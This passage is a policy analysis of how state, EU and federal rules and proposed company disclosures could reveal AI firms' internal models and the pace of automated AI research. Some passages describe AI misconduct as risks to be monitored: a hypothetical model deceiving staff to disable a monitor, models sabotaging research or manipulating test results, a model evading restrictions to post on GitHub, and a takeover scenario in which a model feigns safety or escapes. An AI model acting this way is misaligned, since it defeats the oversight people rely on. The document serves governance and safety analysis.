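California's SB 53 and Illinois's law both require companies to provide an anonymous internal channel for whistleblowers and to update the employee monthly. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mistakenly presents this requirement as the reason Illinois's protection is stronger than California's. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

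### Europe's question about AI research

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how companies that sign it can comply with the AI Act. Measure 7.1 of its safety chapter calls for a description of how companies use a model to develop and oversee other models. This comes closer to covering the automation of AI research than anything in the three state laws.

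The description goes in a Model Report, a detailed account of a model and its risks that a company must provide when it places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a purely internal model, European officials would mainly receive the company's high-level framework.

But Kwon and Casper also describe how an internal model could count as being on the market. Under a recital of the AI Act, a model counts once its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, and the Act's definition of putting into service includes a company's "own use". A model that staff use for programming normally has tools and access to company systems, so it is arguably part of an AI system. On that reading, the company would have to submit a Model Report when internal use began. Kwon and Casper do not resolve the tension between their two conclusions, and they say that key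 boundaries of the Act remain untested.

Companies that sign must also report serious incidents throughout a model's life, even if they never release it. These include serious cybersecurity breaches, and the attack on Hugging Face fits that description much better than it fits California's definition.

| Rule | Who reports | What they report about internal use | When | To whom | What the public sees |
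|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Large developers; smaller ones report incidents only | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments; incidents | Every three months by default; incidents within 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | The company's framework; anonymised incident totals from 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice, published July 2025 | Companies that sign it and have models posing systemic risk | Use of a model to develop and oversee models; serious incidents | When the model goes on the market, which might include the start of internal use; incidents as they occur | EU officials | No automatic publication of the Model Report |
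| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers; smaller ones report incidents only | The same summaries as in California; incidents | Every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | The company's framework; a list of large developers; anonymised incident totals from 2028 |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from January 2028 | Large developers; smaller ones report incidents only | The same summaries; incidents; compliance with the framework | Every three months by default; incidents within 72 hours; audit once a year | Emergency management agency; attorney general for incidents and audits | The company's framework; redacted audit; anonymised incident totals by 2029 |

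### A model that stays inside for four months

Suppose a large developer working in all three states starts using a model on 1 February 2028, retires it on 31 May and never offers it to anyone outside the company. The developer has signed the EU Code and sends its state summaries at the end of each calendar quarter.

The states would not require a public report on this model, because they require one only when a company makes a model available to a third party. If the company had assessed the model's risks, California, New York and Illinois would receive a confidential summary by 31 March, 59 days after internal use began. The next summary would arrive on 30 June, a month after the company retired the model. EU officials would receive either a Model Report around 1 February or no report specific to the model, depending on how they read the recital.

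If nothing went wrong, the public might never learn that the model existed. The company's published framework would describe its general approach to internal models, and New York's list would include the company. Neither would show that in February the company had a much stronger model than its customers did.

Now suppose that on 1 April staff discover that the model has deceived them in order to disable a monitor, and the company accepts that this counts as a critical safety incident. The company would have to report it to New York and Illinois by 4 April and to California by 16 April. The states' annual reports would appear around January 2029, nine months after the discovery, and would count the incident in an anonymised total. When companies report incidents to California and New York, they must say whether internal use was involved. Those states could therefore publish a separate count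 of such incidents, but their laws do not require them to.

The public might learn more from the Illinois audit. If the auditor finished in December 2028, the company would have to publish a redacted report in January, which might show that it had broken its rules on internal models. Readers would still not know the model's capabilities or how much research it had done, so the audit would hardly help them judge whether an intelligence explosion had been under way that spring.

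### Unclear scope, periodic checks and unverified summaries

In early 2026, Kwon and Casper compared the California, New York and EU rules with a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found gaps in scope, in the timing of assessments and in what regulators can find out for themselves.

The scope is unclear partly because California and New York require a company's framework to cover how it reviews risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither law defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the amount of computing power or the importance of the work. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype that carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face, so a company might not have considered that use extensive. This uncertainty doesn't affect the quarterly summaries, which cover any assessment of catastrophic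 risk from internal use, extensive or not.

Periodic assessment suits a product that changes only with each new version, but staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or make several variants of it between reports. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and alters daily through February. By March the model may be much more capable, even though each change looked too small to report. The EU Code links new assessments to material changes in a model, but the company decides which changes are material.

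Even a recent assessment can miss a great deal. For example, a summary based only on Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview would have falsely reassured California, even if Anthropic had written it honestly.

Regulators also cannot easily check what companies tell them. California and New York ask for summaries, not test results or logs, and neither has an independent way to verify them. The federal bill would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and model weights, but officials would first need to know which companies to ask, and a company that used its model only internally might give them no reason to ask. Illinois's audits, which came after Kwon and Casper's analysis, should make verification easier, because an auditor can compare a company's reports with its internal documents. But the audits are only annual and test compliance more than capability.

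### Reporting when a stronger model arrives

Delaney and colleagues propose a single reporting standard intended to satisfy California, New York and the EU. They advise companies to write a risk report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the example, the company would write a report on 1 February instead of a summary two months later. For Mythos Preview, the standard would have meant a report around 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement.

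The report should argue that the model is safe enough to use, and describe the safeguards and the remaining risks. It should also include indicators for each combination of a threat and the factors that make it dangerous. Companies would send most of the indicators on insider threats to regulators in confidence. This makes sense because a public list of weak points could help a few people misuse a powerful model.

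Delaney and colleagues think companies can generally limit their reports to the most capable or highest-risk internal model. The risk criterion matters because comparing models by size alone would not have singled out the prototype in the attack on Hugging Face.

An argument for safety is more useful than a statement that a company has completed its checks, because a regulator can see which claim the argument depends on and ask for evidence of it. But the advice is not legally binding, and it lets the company decide when a model is "substantially" more capable.

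### Federal review before release

The federal government has no equivalent of the states' quarterly summaries. Its voluntary review, which resulted from the June 2026 executive order, covers models that companies intend to release.

*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading AI companies agreed at the White House on 4 August to an arrangement under which they can give the government a qualifying model for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the arrangement. Officials reportedly asked for models as close to launch-ready as possible. According to one person familiar with the briefing, they had not clearly defined which models qualify.

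The preference for launch-ready models limits what officials can learn about internal use. If staff used a model for four months before release, the government might see it only in the fourth month. The review would not apply to a model the company never planned to release. Companies had apparently expected in July to submit models at about the same stage, so the August framework did little to shorten this delay.

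Under one reported term, companies would hold the model in a high-security environment during the review, log access to it and limit their own employees' use. This could prevent a company from relying heavily on a model while officials were still testing it. But staff might already have used it for months before the review, and the restriction would give the company a reason to submit the model as late as possible.

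The public would learn little from the review. The June order allows the government to classify the tests that decide which models qualify. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group quoted by Nolan, objects that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Secrecy may protect details of dangerous abilities, but outsiders then cannot tell whether an unreviewed model did not qualify or the company chose not to submit it.

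The White House Accord of late September was also voluntary and contained few details. Sam Altman, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, described it as an agreement to establish standards and best practices for safety. Those standards might eventually lead to reports on internal models, but the accord sets no date for such reports.

### What a stock market listing adds

Securities law, which is meant to protect investors, can also reveal information about AI companies. Before selling shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, which describes its business, finances and risks. Anthropic filed one before its listing in November 2026.

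Company accounts show total spending on research and development, which helps outsiders gauge the scale of research. But companies don't have to separate spending on experiments run by AI agents from spending on those run by people. A company's research spending could double because it handed more work to AI, or because it bought chips and hired staff for ordinary projects. The total would therefore do little to help outsiders tell an intelligence explosion from heavily funded but gradual progress.

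According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic states in its S-1 that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". This weakens the case for reading Dario Amodei's September essay as a sign that Anthropic was slowing down. It does not show that Anthropic was speeding up, since lawyers would want to keep a policy proposal separate from a business forecast in any case.

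Companies have good reason to word such filings carefully, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue if a registration statement contains a false statement or leaves out an important fact it needed to include. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but its penalty is at most $1 million, while investors' losses after a large offering could be far greater. Statements in an S-1 may therefore be more reliable than those in a blog post, although they cover only what matters to investors.

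The same liability can discourage disclosure after the listing. Mowshowitz suggests that if Anthropic now published pretraining scores like OpenAI's, investors could ask why the scores were not in the S-1, and could then challenge every choice behind them. He does not know how serious this risk is. Until 14 December, Anthropic was also in a quiet period, a time after a share sale when companies limit their public statements to avoid appearing to promote the shares.

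These restrictions did not require complete silence, since Amodei's December essay appeared during the quiet period. A stock listing alone does not prevent a company from publishing its scores either, since Microsoft's shares have traded publicly for decades. Legal caution is a plausible reason for Anthropic's silence until 14 December, but a weaker one afterwards. If Anthropic still published no scores in the following months, the more likely explanation would be that it chose not to.

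As a listed company, Anthropic must also publish regular financial reports. These are quarterly, like California's internal-use summaries, but anyone can read them. But US law does not generally require a listed company to announce every important development immediately, so a strong internal model could go unmentioned for some time. If OpenAI becomes equally cautious around its own planned listing, the public could temporarily lose some of the most detailed voluntary disclosures by any AI company.

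## Proposals for what companies should disclose

A company can comply with the state laws on internal use without telling anyone how much of its research AI does or how fast that research is moving. Three papers from 2026 propose more specific disclosures. Charnock and colleagues list questions about the models companies use internally. In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics of how far AI has taken over AI research and how well people oversee it. In September, Chan and a largely different group of colleagues proposed standard reports to governments and auditors.

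### Fifteen questions about internal models

Charnock and colleagues want companies to publish summaries that answer 15 questions, and to give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

| Category | Questions | Scenarios the answers bear on most |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones? How do they score on benchmarks relevant to AI research? What share of internal computing power for running models goes to them? How do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Intelligence explosion; gradual progress |
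| Usage | What tasks do they do? How long do they run without human steering? What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how? | Intelligence explosion; misaligned agents |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards apply? How has the company tried to defeat them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how easily people can monitor them? | Misaligned agents |
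| Governance | Which uses are banned? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which behaviours does the company watch for, and how would it respond? How does it update its practices? Who has access? | Misaligned agents; a few insiders with sole access |

The question about differences in ability concerns the capability gap, but a company could answer it vaguely. Charnock and colleagues therefore also want scores on benchmarks such as RE-Bench, which compares AI agents with human experts on research engineering. Similar gains every quarter would suggest gradual progress, while gains that kept growing would suggest an intelligence explosion. However, they acknowledge that the best models may soon be too strong for these tests to measure.

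The duty to report significant changes matters more than the 90-day limit. If Anthropic had filed a report the day before its staff got Mythos Preview, the 90-day limit alone would have let it wait until late May to report the model, more than six weeks after announcing it. But the company would decide which changes are significant, as under the EU Code.

The share of computing power that a company reports for internal models depends on how it measures that share. Charnock and colleagues would accept a figure based on tokens, chip hours or computing operations. If an internal model produces 30% of the tokens but needs three times as much computing power per token as the public model, it uses 56% of the computing power. The definition of an internal model is also ambiguous. Charnock and colleagues count a public model as internally deployed if staff use it for AI research, but they describe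 this question as comparing internal models with public ones. A company whose researchers used only a public model could therefore answer either 100% or 0%.

A company could also give an honest but misleading answer about how long its agents generally run without human steering. Suppose 95 of every 100 runs last one minute and the other five last a full day. The company could say that its agents generally run for a minute, although the five long runs account for almost 99% of the agents' working time. Reporting the share of total running time for each range of run lengths would avoid this.

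Access figures are the most useful disclosure for the scenario in which only a few insiders can use a model, but outsiders also need to know how long the model has been in use. A dozen people using a much stronger model would be unremarkable in its first week of testing and far more worrying after six months. Charnock and colleagues considered asking how long each model had been in use but gave that question lower priority. It deserves higher priority, because the answer would also let outsiders measure disclosure delay directly.

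Charnock and colleagues prioritise four questions for companies unwilling to answer everything. These cover the behaviours a company monitors, its safeguards, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, and how much of the training process people review. A company that answered only these would reveal a good deal about the risk of misaligned agents and something about the capability gap, but would not have to disclose who had access to its internal models.

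### Measuring how much research AI does

Chan and colleagues' March paper explains how to calculate each of its 14 metrics, how each could mislead and how sensitive each is. Five are especially relevant to the rival scenarios.

**Researcher time.** Software would classify what researchers have on their screens, and the company would report the mean and median share of time they spend on each activity. A shift from writing code and designing experiments to directing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence that AI was taking over research tasks. A fall in checking time, say from ten hours a week to two, is harder to interpret, because it could mean that agents make fewer mistakes or that people have become less careful. Companies could tell which by also tracking defects in AI-generated work, another proposed metric. Time tracking misses thinking done away from the screen, and staff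 may object to the surveillance.

**Distribution of computing power.** Companies would report how they divide their computing power among training, evaluation, experiments, AI agents working for staff, and outside customers. If agents and customers both used twice as much as last year, the cause would probably be ordinary growth. If customers' use doubled while agents' use rose eightfold, staff would probably be delegating more work to agents. But the split can hide increased automation when models become more efficient. If an agent needs a quarter of the computing power it did before, the company can get four times as much work from the same share of its chips.

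**Capital share of research spending** is the percentage of the research budget that goes on computing power:

capital share = (computing costs for research ÷ total research spending) × 100

A company that spends $6 billion on computing power for research, $3 billion on staff and $1 billion on everything else has a capital share of 60%. Spending another $10 billion on running AI researchers would raise the share to 80%, but so would spending it on one large training run designed entirely by people. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest reading the capital share alongside the distribution of computing power. They also expect human labour to become more valuable until AI can do everything, so rising pay could hold the share down even as automation advances.

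**AI use in high-stakes decisions.** The people responsible for launching a large training run, dividing computing power among teams or deploying a model would fill in a survey about AI's role in the decision. They would record whether AI had proposed the options, supplied the analysis, drafted the documents or made recommendations that people adopted with little change. They would also rate how crucial its involvement was and describe how they oversaw it. The answers are relevant to an intelligence explosion because choosing the direction of research may be one of the last tasks that only people can do. A misaligned AI could also do more damage by advising on these decisions than in routine coding. But staff may understate their reliance on AI to protect their reputations, and heavy use does not mean that the advice was good.

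**Subversion incidents.** Companies would count attempts by AI systems to sabotage experiments, insert hidden vulnerabilities, manipulate test results or otherwise subvert real research. For each attempt, they would record how severe it was, how they detected it, and whether the system seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions.

Better monitoring can raise this count even as models' behaviour improves. A company that caught 10% of 200 attempts one year and 50% of 100 attempts the next would report a rise from 20 to 50. Chan and colleagues also propose controlled tests in which a company tells a model to subvert its research and measures how often the monitors notice. Dividing the number of incidents caught by this detection rate would give the true totals of 200 and 100 if real attempts were as easy to catch as staged ones. A model trying to hide would probably be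 harder to catch.

Even accurate figures on automation may not reflect the pace of progress, because the tasks people still do limit the overall speed (Amdahl's law). If AI does 95% of research tasks almost instantly, but people still take half as long to choose a project's direction as the whole project used to take, research goes only twice as fast. Automating the last 5% of tasks would remove the remaining delay but barely change the measured share. Chan and colleagues add that many of their metrics detect automation only after it has happened, when there may be less time to respond.

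### Data on the returns to research effort

The September reports would help officials judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, whether one has begun, and how well people oversee AI research. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote the paper, so mandatory reporting has some support inside two companies that would have to comply.

To judge the likelihood, officials need better estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort. In Chan and colleagues' model, once AI does all the research, software quality *A* grows at this rate:

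growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Here *c* is a constant, λ reflects how much extra research labour speeds up progress, and β reflects how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing λ by β gives *r*.

Existing central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. At those values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, so progress would keep accelerating. If λ were 0.80 instead, *r* would be 0.79, each doubling would take 16% longer than the last, and progress would slow. Existing data cannot rule this out, because the 90% credible intervals for two of the three subfields studied run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71.

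Company records could reduce this uncertainty because existing estimates measure research labour by the number of people publishing papers in a field. When software quality and labour both grow steadily, *r* equals the number of doublings in quality divided by the number in labour. For example, three doublings of quality and two of labour would give an *r* of 1.5. If including research done by AI agents inside companies raised the number of labour doublings to four, *r* would be 0.75.

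Chan and colleagues therefore want to know how companies divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI researchers. Even with these data, estimates may credit research labour with progress that depended on more chips, because computing power grew quickly over the same period. The estimates may also be too low, because most leave out improvements made after pretraining.

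Even a reliable value above 1 would show only that an explosion was possible if nothing else held it back, not that one had started.

To detect the start, companies would report what fraction of research contributions come from AI and how quickly their algorithms become more efficient. The March paper measures efficiency by the computing power needed to reach a fixed benchmark score. If a score that took 100 units of computing power last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. Better data or larger training runs can also raise the figure.

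| Information | What would support a scenario | What would count against it | Main recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time | Explosion: people quickly move from doing research to directing AI | Most time still goes on people's own research | The company itself, with tools from outside groups |
| Distribution of computing power | Explosion: internal agents' use grows much faster than customers' use | Both grow at the same rate, with no large fall in running costs | Governments in confidence; outside groups can make rough estimates |
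| Capital share | Explosion: the share rises because of spending on AI researchers | The share rises only because of training runs or chip prices | Governments in confidence |
| AI in high-stakes decisions | Explosion: AI sets research directions with little human revision | People still originate and revise the main decisions | Governments in confidence |
| Subversion incidents | Misaligned agents: severe, goal-directed attempts increase while detection stays constant | Few attempts despite a high detection rate in realistic tests | Governments in confidence |
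| Returns to research effort | Explosion: *r* is reliably above 1 | *r* is reliably below 1 | Governments and auditors |
| Efficiency gains | Explosion: gains accelerate with constant chips and staff | Gains continue at the old rate | Governments and auditors |
| Who has access | Insiders: a few people keep a far stronger model to themselves for months | Many staff, or outsiders, can use it | Regulators and trusted evaluators, with a public summary |

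Chan and colleagues also suggest that governments consider requiring independent evaluations before internal use, or placing auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. If Mythos Preview had been independently evaluated before internal use, at least one outsider would have known about the model before 24 February. METR's embedded team at Anthropic resembles the proposal for auditors, but Anthropic agreed to it voluntarily.

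### Objections to disclosure

**Trade secrets.** Disclosing how a company divides its computing power can reveal its research strategy, or reveal a new training run long before the model is released. The usual proposed solution is tiered access, in which the public gets a summary and regulators or evaluators get the details under confidentiality. This protects most secrets, but the public must trust conclusions it cannot check. Charnock and colleagues also suggest short delays. For example, a company could tell auditors immediately which family an internal model belongs to and tell the public later. Such delays do more harm when AI is progressing faster.

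If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to AI-run research, competitors might hurry to do the same. Chan and colleagues suggest reporting industry-wide totals for some metrics, which would hide who was ahead. But like METR's combined report on four companies, such totals could also hide that one company was advancing much faster than the others. If four companies progressed at their usual pace and a fifth at three times its usual pace, the average would be only 1.4 times the usual pace. Officials who received each company's figures could see the difference, but the public could not.

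Disclosure could help attackers get around a company's safeguards. In reply, Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment training, which shapes how a model behaves, from safeguards that catch specific violations. Companies can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness, but should share the details of monitors only with trusted evaluators. This reply is persuasive for human attackers but less complete for misaligned models, because agents with broad access to a company's files might find those details.

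Charnock and colleagues did not estimate the cost of the reports they propose, but they expect most of it to come from setting up the reporting system. Companies already track their chips and research budgets, so cost is a weak objection to reporting capital share. It is a stronger objection to reporting the number of subversion incidents or defects, because counting them may require new monitoring systems.

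**Gaming the figures** is harder to prevent. A company could halve its apparent use of AI agents by classifying half of the agents' work as experiments. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead because their reports leave a written record that others can check later. This argument is more convincing for false statements than for omissions. METR could point out omissions from Anthropic's public risk report only because METR had seen the private version.

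Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention. They recommend that independent groups check the companies' results or collect the data themselves with standard methods. Neither measure would help if companies stopped looking for problems, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices closely. Confidential reviews reduce the damage to a company's reputation but not the risk that regulators will act on what they learn.

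### Releasing models sooner

AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* proposes a different remedy, releasing models promptly to keep the capability gap small. It tentatively advises against delaying public release unless the company also slows development and internal use.

The argument concerns a takeover by misaligned AI, or by AI serving a small group. In this scenario, a company uses each model to build a stronger one until it has a model capable of taking over. Even if the takeover happened only after release, that model's goals would depend on the earlier models that did the research inside the company. Safety checks before release could therefore come too late. A sufficiently capable model might pretend to be safe, outmanoeuvre the people deciding whether to release it, or escape. In the meantime, a large gap between internal and released models would leave outsiders with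 little understanding of what was coming and weaker tools for responding to it.

The post criticises California's SB 53 because the law requires a public report before a release, which could delay the release but not the internal use that the author considers more dangerous.

The case for holding models back is strongest when release would give attackers new capabilities. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* says that Anthropic aimed with Mythos Preview to let defenders get ahead before less responsible actors had similar capabilities. Delaney and Acharya call such a head start an "adaptation buffer", a period when security firms can use a new model to find and repair flaws before attackers get access to it.

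AI Futures Notes accepts that delaying a model's public release probably reduces misuse in the short term. The author finds the effect over roughly one to five years unclear, and thinks delay is probably harmful after that because society would be less prepared if a large jump in public capabilities followed. Prompt release could also let competitors use the model for their own research or train on its outputs, which the author considers plausibly the biggest drawback. The author suggests that safeguards could block the use of public models for frontier AI research, but this would preserve the gap between public and internal models in the ability that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

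Defenders' need for time to prepare justifies restricting access to a dangerous model, but not concealing it, because they cannot prepare for capabilities they do not know about. In Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy argued in 2025 that companies should disclose dangerous capabilities closer to when they notice them. A company could do this while giving only selected defenders access to the model.

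AI Futures Notes considers limited access a poor substitute for release because wide use reveals what a model can do. This matters for anyone trying to identify which scenario is under way, since a company's report covers only the abilities it thought to test. Still, Mythos Preview's hacking ability was a good reason to give defenders a head start, and prompt disclosure would have shortened it only slightly.

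Withholding a model from the public does much less good when its main danger is that it speeds up AI research, because the company can still use it for that research. One reader of the post replied that the answer is to delay development and internal deployment.

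## How partial and delayed evidence distorts public judgement

Until companies adopt such disclosures or laws require them, outsiders have to judge AI progress from evidence that is late and usually selective. The 2026 cases differed in how long outsiders waited, who decided what was released, and whether anyone independent could check it.

| Case | What outsiders got | Delay | Who chose what came out | Whether outsiders checked it |
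|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | A leaked draft, then a system card | 30 days to the leak, 42 to the announcement | Nobody chose the leak; Anthropic chose the rest | METR tested the model but could give only a minimum time horizon |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | Mathematical proofs | Unknown | OpenAI | In part: about 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check |
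| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Computer code | About six weeks, if the unreleased model did all the work | A mathematician at Anthropic | Yes, but only the proof, not the model |
| Employees' accounts to Axios | Descriptions without figures | Unknown | The employees and a reporter | No, though neither company denied having much stronger models |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Reports by the victim, OpenAI and outside researchers | 10 days until OpenAI named itself, 46 until the full account | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Yes, for one week of events |
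| Other incidents | Statements by companies and a government | About 70 to 141 days | Mostly the companies | Mostly the companies' word |
| Anthropic's automation index | The share of research that Claude leads | About two to seven weeks | Anthropic | No; Anthropic's own models did the rating |
| OpenAI's pretraining scores | A chart | Months | OpenAI | No |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Conclusions without most of the key evidence | 7 days after the study ended | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions | METR saw the data, but readers cannot |
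| Summaries required by state law | Nothing | No date for publication | Officials, who must keep them confidential | No independent check until Illinois's audits begin in 2028 |

The most thoroughly checked evidence is among the least informative about which scenario is under way. Anyone can verify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the proof reveals little about how much AI speeds up research. METR's study addresses that question directly, but Infobae reports that METR conceded the public has to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.

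A short publication delay can also mislead readers about how old the evidence is. METR published within a week of finishing its study, but the oldest of the recent unreleased models it covered had completed training in July, according to The Indian Express. The public therefore learned how that model affected the trend at least three months after its training ended.

### How a delay hides a change of pace

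Suppose a company releases each model three months after finishing it, and its models improve by 15 ECI points a year, roughly the pace of the best public models since April 2024. The capability gap is then a quarter of 15, or 3.75 points.

Now suppose progress inside the company tripled three months ago, to 45 points a year. The gap has grown to 11.25 points, which is nine months of progress at the old pace. But the newest public model dates from just before the change, so the public record is the same as if nothing had happened. The likelihood ratio between the two scenarios is therefore 1, and someone with only the public record should not change their mind, however carefully they study it.

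A delay can hide a slowdown as well as a speedup. Suppose the public sees each model three months after the company builds it. If progress inside the company had stopped three months ago, the gap between internal and public models would now be zero, but the public would have kept seeing better models during those months. A constant delay therefore makes outsiders underestimate the pace of progress when it is speeding up and overestimate it when it is slowing down.

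Delays also change, which can make the public trend misleading for much longer. If internal progress is steady, the pace that the public sees is:

public pace = internal pace × (1 − yearly change in the delay, in years)

Suppose a company doubles its internal pace from 15 to 30 points a year while its release delay grows from three months to nine over the year. The public sees only six months of progress that year, or 15 points, which matches the old trend. If the internal pace had stayed at 15 and the delay had shrunk from six months to two, the public would have seen 16 months of progress, or 20 points, and might have concluded that research was accelerating.

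The delay between finishing a model and releasing it can change for reasons unrelated to research. Safety tests, export controls and a shortage of chips for serving customers can lengthen it, and a rival's launch can shorten it. Knowing models' completion dates as well as their release dates would remove this source of error.

The delay also matters because, as Kwon and Casper write, internal deployment is "upstream" of public deployment. A company can use its hidden models to build the models it later releases. By the time outsiders can examine a model, the company may already have used it to develop the next one.

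### Why detecting the change takes several releases

When models from the faster period begin to reach the public, a single high score could reflect a lasting acceleration or just one unusually good model, so outsiders still have to rule out other explanations.

The table continues the example of the tripled pace, with a release every two months. It shows how many points public models have gained since the last model from before the change. The one-off jump is five points, after which progress continues at the old pace.

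| Release | Months since the change inside | Steady progress | One-off jump | Tripled pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Second | 7 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Third | 9 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 |

The first release cannot distinguish a jump from an acceleration. The second separates them by five points and the third by ten.

Five points may not be enough, because real scores are irregular. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released 28 days after GPT-5.1, scored 4.0 points higher, a rate of 52 points a year. GPT-5.4, released 28 days after GPT-5.3 Codex, scored only 0.2 points higher, a rate of 3 points a year. Each score is also uncertain. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 155.4 to 165.8, though part of that uncertainty probably affects all recent models alike and matters less when comparing them.

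A cautious observer might therefore suspect an acceleration after seven months and be fairly confident after nine. By then the company's internal models would have gained about 34 points since the change, which would have taken more than two years at the old pace. If the pace had doubled instead of tripled, the scores expected from a jump and from an acceleration would not differ by ten points until the sixth release, after 15 months.

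METR had a similar problem with time horizons. According to *METR Time Horizons*, a blog post about the 2026 update to METR's estimates, METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. METR noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this. That was too few to tell whether horizons were growing about fivefold a year, as a five-month doubling time implies, or sixteenfold, as a three-month doubling time implies.

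Mythos Preview's high score had two possible explanations. METR could test them against scores from unreleased models, but the public had to wait for more releases.

### What companies choose to announce

The Associated Press notes in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that most details about AI and its risks have come from the companies themselves. A company that publishes voluntarily can wait until it has something striking to report.

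Suppose an outsider puts the chance of a fast scenario, in which AI is rapidly accelerating a company's research, at 30%. These figures are also illustrative. The company would announce striking automation figures with probability 0.9 in the fast scenario and 0.6 in the slow one. After an announcement, the outsider's belief should be:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

The announcement raises the belief only from 30% to 39%. Now suppose an independent group measures the pace of research and would report rapid acceleration with probability 0.9 in the fast scenario and 0.1 in the slow one. Such a report would raise the belief from 30% to 79%. The announcement and the report are equally likely in the fast scenario, so the report raises the belief more only because it is less likely in the slow one.

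Choosing among several measures can easily produce a probability as high as 0.6 in the slow scenario. Suppose a company tracks five independent measures, and each has a one-in-six chance of rising strikingly even though research is not accelerating much. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (5/6)⁵, or about 60%. If the chance for each measure is 37% in the fast scenario, the company will have something striking to announce about 90% of the time.

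The same company could provide stronger evidence by naming one measure in advance and publishing it whatever the result. A striking rise in that measure would be 2.2 times as likely in the fast scenario, so seeing one would raise the outsider's belief in that scenario from 30% to about 49%. This is a good reason to prefer reports on a fixed schedule with fixed questions.

METR found that Anthropic's February risk report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal tests of AI research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration. When a company chooses which evidence to publish, it can make progress look faster if it wants to impress people, or slower if it wants to reassure them.

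A company's silence is also evidence, but whether it makes the fast scenario more or less likely depends on the company's motives. With the probabilities above, silence would be four times as likely in the slow scenario, so the outsider should lower the chance of the fast scenario from 30% to about 10%. But suppose the company would often conceal a real acceleration, announcing it with a probability of only 0.5. Silence would then raise the chance of the fast scenario to about 35%, and an announcement would lower it to 26%. Two people who disagree about how open a company is can therefore revise their estimates in opposite directions when it says nothing.

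Mowshowitz reports that METR's November study led many people to expect advanced AI sooner. He calls this sensible but argues that anyone who made a major change had probably misjudged the earlier evidence. A large change after strong evidence is not itself a sign of a mistake, though he may be right about people who ignored what companies had already disclosed. In the example, an independent measurement would raise the belief from 30% to 79% about a third of the time and lower it to about 5% the rest of the time. The average, weighted by how often each result occurs, is still 30%.

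### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to play down

AI companies need money from investors and compete with each other for researchers, so they have reason to describe their unreleased models as impressive. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* argues that the industry does much of its marketing by asking people to imagine how capable future models will be. It finds the timing of OpenAI's philosophical post about Astra suspect, because cheaper competitors were putting pressure on the company's prices.

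A claim's timing helps outsiders judge how much to learn from it, though timing alone does not make the claim false. On 1 September, two days before launching Astra, OpenAI said the model was significantly more capable than its best public one, according to CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. Companies say something similar before most major launches, so the statement was weak evidence of an unusual advance, though customers could soon test the claim. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, quotes the same words, "significantly more capable", about internal OpenAI models that followed Astra. Customers could not test those models, so exaggeration carried less risk.

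But regulation and competition give companies reasons to disclose less. A company that reports rapid automation may prompt governments to intervene, and one that explains how it achieved this may help its rivals. Sam McCandlish used the second argument to defend Anthropic's redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces.

The same company can have reasons to overstate some figures and understate others. Anthropic published a steep rise in the share of research that Claude leads, which makes its product look valuable. But METR found that Anthropic's public risk report understated the acceleration, on a question that could trigger the company's own safety commitments. Readers can ask what would follow for the company if people believed a figure. Figures that help sell a product are more likely to be too high, and figures that would oblige the company to slow down or add safeguards are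 more likely to be too low.

Statements that harm the company making them deserve more weight. OpenAI gained little commercially from admitting that a model had evaded restrictions to post on GitHub. A company would rarely make such an admission if it were untrue, so the likelihood ratio is high. But admissions can be selective. A company may disclose a small failure, already fixed, to suggest that it has no larger ones.

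### The company that discloses most

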